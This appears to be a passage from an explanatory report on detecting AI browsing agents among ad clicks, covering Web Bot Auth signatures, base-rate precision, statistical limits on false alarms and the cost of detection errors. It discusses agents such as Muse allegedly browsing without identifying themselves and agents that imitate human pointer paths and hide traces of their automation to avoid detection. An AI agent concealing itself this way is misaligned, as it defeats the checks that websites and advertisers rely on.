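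Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This is also an allegation, but it could matter if Amazon proves it, because the ruling depended on what those servers did.

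Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. But users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions, so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits. The message doesn't show how many visits Amazon missed, or whether anyone shopping by hand saw it by mistake.

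### How an agent can sign a request

Perplexity could have named its agent in the user-agent string. But that string is easy to fake, so if a website gives ChatGPT Agent special treatment based on its name, scrapers will soon use the same name. **Web Bot Auth** is a method for proving the name with a digital signature. Its developers have been working on it through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

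The agent's operator first creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a standard address on its own website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.

When the agent opens the accounting firm's landing page, its software writes a short text containing the name of the firm's website, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key and sends the signature in the request's headers, along with the details needed to check it. Another header can contain the address where the firm can find the operator's public keys.

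The firm's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens its visitors, gets the public key and rebuilds the signed text from the request. It then checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.

A toy example shows how one key can check what the other has signed. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides use the number 33. A standard calculation turns the text into a number, here 4. To sign it, the operator raises 4 to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

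4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

The firm raises the signature to the power of the public key and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4

The firm also calculates the number from the text. If it gets 4, the signature is valid. If somebody has copied the signature into a request to another website, the text contains that website's name instead and might produce 9, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, so real keys are far larger. Web Bot Auth also commonly uses a different formula, but the two keys have the same roles.

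An operator may sign the website's name in a request without signing the full page address, which contains the GCLID, Google's code for the ad click. Someone who obtained the signed headers could then reuse them with another GCLID on the same website until the signature expired. Signing the full address prevents this. Including a single-use number in the signed text also helps if the website keeps a record of the numbers it has received.

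The agent would need to sign its request to Google separately. A signature made for the accounting firm's website won't pass a check by Google's click tracker, because the tracker has a different address.

### Which agents sign

Most of the agents known to sign their requests run on servers. Cloudflare's first list of signed agents, from August 2025, included ChatGPT Agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and two services that run browsers for other companies' agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Amazon's cloud business has since offered signing in the browser it rents to agent developers, and Google has experimented with signing for agents on its own servers.

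Amazon's disputes over Comet and Muse show how incomplete that adoption is.

Signing is harder for a local agent. A cloud provider can keep the private key on its own servers, but a key included in software on millions of home computers wouldn't stay secret for long. The browser could instead ask the operator's server to sign each request, but this would add a delay and reveal to the operator which websites the agent visits. The browser would also have to separate the agent's clicks from the user's, since both come from the same browser.

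The commercial incentives for agents to identify themselves are mixed. A signature can let an agent skip CAPTCHAs on websites that accept it, but it also makes the agent easy to block. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself partly so that Amazon could decide whether to let it in.

### What a signature proves

The table shows what the accounting firm could learn from a click on its ad.

| The request has | What the firm learns | What it still doesn't know |
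|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | A system holding the operator's private key signed a request to the firm's website | Who the user is, and whether they wanted this click |
| A signature that fails the check | The signature has expired, or someone has altered, copied or wrongly made it | Who sent the request |
| No signature | The request didn't come from an agent that signs every request | Whether it came from a person, a scripted bot or an agent that doesn't sign |

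A valid signature is much stronger evidence of where a click came from than a fingerprint or a pointer path. It works on a single request, needs no script, and shouldn't wrongly flag a person who uses a screen reader or Tor in an ordinary browser. But it identifies the operator's system, where the language model may not have chosen every click. If a user takes over a cloud browser and clicks an ad by hand, the provider may sign that request too.

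The signature also doesn't show that the operator is trustworthy. Anyone, including someone running a click-fraud scheme, can set up a website, publish a key and sign requests, so the firm would still have to decide which operators to trust. An operator could also sign a record of the user's approval, but the firm would be relying on the operator to report that approval truthfully.

Clicks are normally unsigned, because people's browsers don't use Web Bot Auth. If Google removed every signed agent click from the accounting firm's bill, the bill would still include clicks from human visitors and from any local agent whose maker had decided not to sign. To tell those apart, Google would have to go back to timing, movement and fingerprints.

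## What a detection rate means for a single ad click

A detector can catch every agent by flagging everyone. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, the Munich study, reports that one model labelled every visitor an agent when its only behavioural measurement was the straightness of the pointer path. Its detection rate was therefore 100%, but its precision, the share of flagged visitors who really were agents, was 33% because a third of the test visitors were agents. On ads where agents made 1% of the clicks, flagging every click would give a precision of 1%.

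Even a good detector's precision, the share of the clicks it flags that really come from agents, depends on how common agents are. Agents make up a much larger share of visits in research tests than they are likely to in an ad campaign. In the FP-Agent data, agents made about 13 visits for every visit by a student.

### When agents are rare

Suppose an advertiser receives 100,000 clicks, 1% of them from agents, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. All these figures are assumed, because none of the tests described so far measured either rate on ad clicks.

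agents flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

people flagged = 99,000 × 0.01 = 990

precision = 950 / (950 + 990) ≈ 49%

A flag would be wrong slightly more often than right. People outnumber agents by 99 to 1, so the 1% of people who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 95% of agents who are correctly flagged. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of agents.

| Assumed share of clicks made by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
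|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 15% | 14,250 | 850 | 94% |

When agents are rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision, the share of flagged clicks that come from agents. If agents make 1% of ad clicks, raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only from 49% to 50%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to 91%.

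### How many ad clicks come from agents?

The closest available measure of agents' share of ad clicks comes from DoubleVerify, and it covers much more than agents. DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) reports that AI bots made "up to 15%" of clicks in unprotected media, or ads run without the company's safeguards. According to PPC Land (2026), DoubleVerify's 2026 annual report dropped the "up to" and put the figure at 15% across the campaigns studied.

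DoubleVerify's fraud lab got this figure while testing its own detection product. The 2025 post doesn't give the number of campaigns or clicks, or the product's false alarm rate. The lab's "AI bots" include crawlers that collect training data and scrapers that disguise themselves, as well as browsers like Comet that shop for a user. The share also varied widely. In some tests, a click was ten times as likely to come from an AI bot as from a person, which would make about 91% of those clicks automated.

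HUMAN Security declines to give a single percentage. Azad and Waters write that invalid click rates vary widely by advertiser, channel and mix of traffic, and that much automated activity has historically come from known crawlers and from scanners that check ads. If that also holds for DoubleVerify's campaigns, AI agents accounted for only a small part of the 15%.

Lunio, which sells protection against invalid clicks, has a larger sample. Its study covered 414 million clicks over nine months, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Max Is Sending Retailers 72% More Invalid Traffic* (2026), a page that Lunio sponsored. MediaPost reports that Lunio classified 5.54% of clicks on retail ads as invalid in the second quarter of 2026. But that figure includes every kind of invalid click, and it leaves out clicks by any agents that Lunio mistook for people.

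Other estimates count visits to websites. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's Solomon puts agents at "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed. That was before a sharp rise. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that agent requests to the websites HUMAN protects were about eight times as high in October as in August. Product and search pages, where ads often appear, received 85% of October's requests, but a request for a page isn't a click on an ad.

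So the shares of 1% and 5% remain assumptions, and the true share may be changing quickly. If agents' share of ad clicks had also risen eightfold, from an assumed 0.1% to 0.8%, the detector's precision would have risen from 9% to 43% in two months with no change to the detector itself.

### What 109 visits can't rule out

The assumed false alarm rate of 1% is also hard to verify. With browser and behavioural data combined, FP-Agent made no mistakes on a test set that included about 109 student visits. If the visits were independent, the upper limit on its true false alarm rate, with 95% confidence, is

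1 − 0.05^(1/109) ≈ 2.7%

If a test produces no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At a false-positive rate of 2.7%, an advertiser who received 100,000 clicks, 1% of them from agents, would see about 2,670 human clicks flagged as agent clicks. Even if the detector also caught all 1,000 agent clicks, only 27% of the clicks it flagged would come from agents. FP-Agent's perfect score doesn't rule out precision this low.

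The limit is higher than 2.7% because Wang and colleagues had each student repeat the tasks, and false alarms would probably cluster among students who move the mouse unusually. In the extreme case, where the detector classifies all of a student's visits the same way, the test contains at most 56 independent observations and the limit rises to about 5.2%. Both limits apply only to people similar to these undergraduates.

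In the Munich study, each test included about 154 human sessions, so the limit on the false alarm rate was 1.9%. The researchers had more than 14,000 human sessions but used only 1,025 in these experiments, to keep the three classes equal. Measuring a false alarm rate doesn't require equal classes, so they could have run the finished detector on the other 13,000 or so. If it had flagged none of them as agents, the limit would have fallen to about 0.02%, at least for people playing puzzle games.

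### The ceiling on catching imitators

Testing a detector on more clicks measures its performance more precisely, but can't help it tell agents from people if their clicks leave nearly the same recordings. Total variation distance measures how much the two groups' recordings differ. Any set of possible recordings has some probability of containing the recording of an agent's click, and some probability of containing that of a person's. The distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if agents and people produce each recording with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same recording.

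In this invented example, the only thing recorded is the pause before the click.

| Pause before the click | People | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Over 5 seconds | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

The set of pauses longer than five seconds has the largest gap, so the distance is 0.1. A detector that flags all of these pauses has a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and no other rule based on the pause can separate the two rates by more than 10 percentage points.

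The same limit applies however complicated the detector is. A detector, whether it is a simple rule or a neural network, ultimately divides the possible recordings into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its detection rate is the probability that an agent's click falls in the flagged set, and its false alarm rate is the same probability for a person's click. The gap between them can't be larger than the largest gap for any set:

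detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.1 and the advertiser tolerates a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 11% of agent clicks. If agents make 1% of 100,000 clicks, the detector would flag at most 110 agent clicks and 990 human clicks, so at most 10% of the flagged clicks would come from agents.

Most detectors would fall short of that ceiling. To reach it, a detector needs a behavior that 11% of agents and only 1% of people show. The long pauses in the table are too common among people for that. To flag only 1% of people, a detector would have to flag one in 30 of the long pauses at random, and it would catch about 1.3% of agents.

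The distance also depends on what the detector records. Discarding data can never increase it, so the ceiling for a script confined to the ad's frame is no higher than for one that covers the whole page. For a click tracker that receives only the connection and headers, the distance between a local agent and its user may be almost zero.

Nobody has measured this distance for ad clicks, so 0.1 is an assumption about a skilled imitator. Today's ordinary agents seem much easier to tell from people. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the agents' pointers jumped to the target while the students' pointers moved across the screen to reach it, and that difference alone puts the distance close to 1. The Munich agents copied human paths but still left traces of their automation software. The ceiling would start to matter for agents that copied human paths and also removed those traces.

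### Twenty clicks from one source

More clicks from the same source raise the ceiling. If the distance for one click is 0.1, the clicks of agents and people can in theory be paired so that the two recordings in a pair are identical nine times out of ten. With 20 independent clicks, the chance that all 20 pairs are identical is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and in those cases a detector has nothing to go on. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false alarm rate by at most

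1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A detector would reach this if one agent click in ten left a trace that people never leave, because a single such trace would identify the agent. Weaker evidence adds up more slowly. Using the pauses in the table, a detector could flag any source with at least seven long pauses in 20 clicks. It would catch 75% of agents but also flag 39% of people, a gap of only 0.36.

Someone looking for an accountant won't click on 20 ads, and a fraudster can spread clicks over many sources, as the operator of Clickbot.A did. An ad company could track one browser across many advertisers and weeks, but it would then have to assume that the same visitor made all the clicks.

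When a person and an agent share a browser, a single visit can include actions by both. The agent may hand the browser back to its user to log in or pay, for example, and Microsoft says its analytics service Clarity can't tell which of them performed an action. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clarity's analysis of more than 5.2 million sessions involving agents. Clarity recorded a checkout in 25.21% of these sessions, compared with 14.65% of sessions by people alone. The higher figure could mean that agents buy more often, or that people use an agent when they already intend to buy.

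Suppose a person makes 18 of a browser's 20 ad clicks and their agent makes the other two. Only those two clicks can differ from what the person would have done, so the upper limit on distinguishing this browser from one without an agent falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the detector flagged the browser and the ad company refunded all 20 clicks, the company would wrongly refund the 18 that the person made.

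The clicks also have to be independent, and an agent's may not be. Software that gets past a detector once may well behave the same way next time and get past it again, so twenty clicks by such an agent could provide little more evidence than one.

### Estimating the share without judging each click

An ad company that can't say which clicks came from agents may still be able to estimate how many did. The share of clicks it flags is a mixture of correctly flagged agents and wrongly flagged people:

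flagged share = detection rate × agent share + false alarm rate × (1 − agent share)

Rearranging this gives

agent share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the first example, the detector flagged 1,940 of 100,000 clicks, or 1.94%:

(0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01

The formula recovers the true share of 1%, even though more than half of the flags were wrong. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An ad company could use it to set a general discount for agent clicks without accusing any particular visitor. But if traffic varies between advertisers as much as Azad and Waters report, a uniform discount would be too large for some advertisers and too small for others.

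The estimate is only as accurate as the two rates put into it. In each row of this table, the true agent share is 1%, and the company still believes its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the detector really does | Share flagged | Estimated agent share |
|---|---|---|
| Performs as believed | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 1.5% of people | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of people | 1.4% | 0.5% |
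| Catches only 63% of agents | 1.6% | 0.7% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate moves the estimate up or down by about half. If the company knew only that the rate was below 2.7%, the limit from FP-Agent's 109 visits, it couldn't rule out that all 1,940 flags were false alarms and that there were no agents. The company also has to measure the rate on ad clicks. Akamai's false alarms tended to be short visits, so a rate measured on longer ones would probably be too low and make agents seem more common than they are.

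The last row of the table could happen without any change to the detector. Meta's Muse launched on 8 September 2026, and by October it sent 59% of the agent requests in HUMAN's data. If a detector still caught 95% of other agents' clicks but only 40% of Muse's (both rates are assumed), its overall detection rate would drop to about 63%. A company that used the August rate to estimate the number of agents would then miss a third of them, while their number was growing.

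For a small advertiser with 1,000 clicks, the detector would flag about 19, but chance alone could easily make that 11 or 28. The estimated share of agent clicks would then range from 0.1% to 1.9%. Agents that imitate people well make every error larger, because the formula divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If that gap is only 0.1, a mistake of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate by about five percentage points.

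### Who pays for each mistake

Lunio's retail study uses an average price of $3.70 a click. At that price, the 100,000 clicks in the first example cost $370,000. If the ad company refunds every flagged click, the money divides as follows.

| Clicks | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, refunded | 950 | $3,515 |
| Agents, missed | 50 | $185 |
| People, refunded by mistake | 990 | $3,663 |

**The advertiser** pays $185 for clicks by agents the detector missed. The total loss may be higher than that. Lunio's chief executive, Nick Morley, has warned that fabricated clicks also corrupt the data that automated bidding systems learn from. Clicks from an agent comparing prices aren't fabricated, but if the agent rarely buys, they could also lead the system to bid on the wrong searches.

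False alarms, on the other hand, give the advertiser 990 free visits, unless it uses the detector to block visitors from its own site. Blocking happens after the click, so the advertiser still pays the $3.70 but turns the person away. If 3% of the 990 would have bought something (also assumed), the advertiser loses about 30 sales. It may lose more by blocking agents whose users wanted to buy.

**The ad company and the publisher** lose the $3,663 refunded by mistake, almost as much as the $3,700 that all 1,000 agent clicks would have cost the advertiser with no detector. The publisher can lose much more than its share of individual clicks. *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from a company that sells publishers protection against such traffic. The company has a commercial interest in the warning, but Tuzhilin described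 a similar practice in 2006, when Google refunded even the valid clicks from publishers it had expelled. A website whose readers often use privacy tools might look suspicious for that reason alone. A publisher paid per click earns money from agents the detector misses, so it has little reason to complain about those errors.

**Users** are affected mainly when a website blocks them or gives them a CAPTCHA. A 1% false alarm rate is only an average. Someone who browses with Tor or moves the mouse in an unusual way may have this trouble on site after site, while most people never do. If a website blocks an agent that is comparing prices, its user has to check that firm's price by hand or go without it. If the agent passes as human, the website may add its clicks to the user's history and choose later ads based on pages the user never saw.
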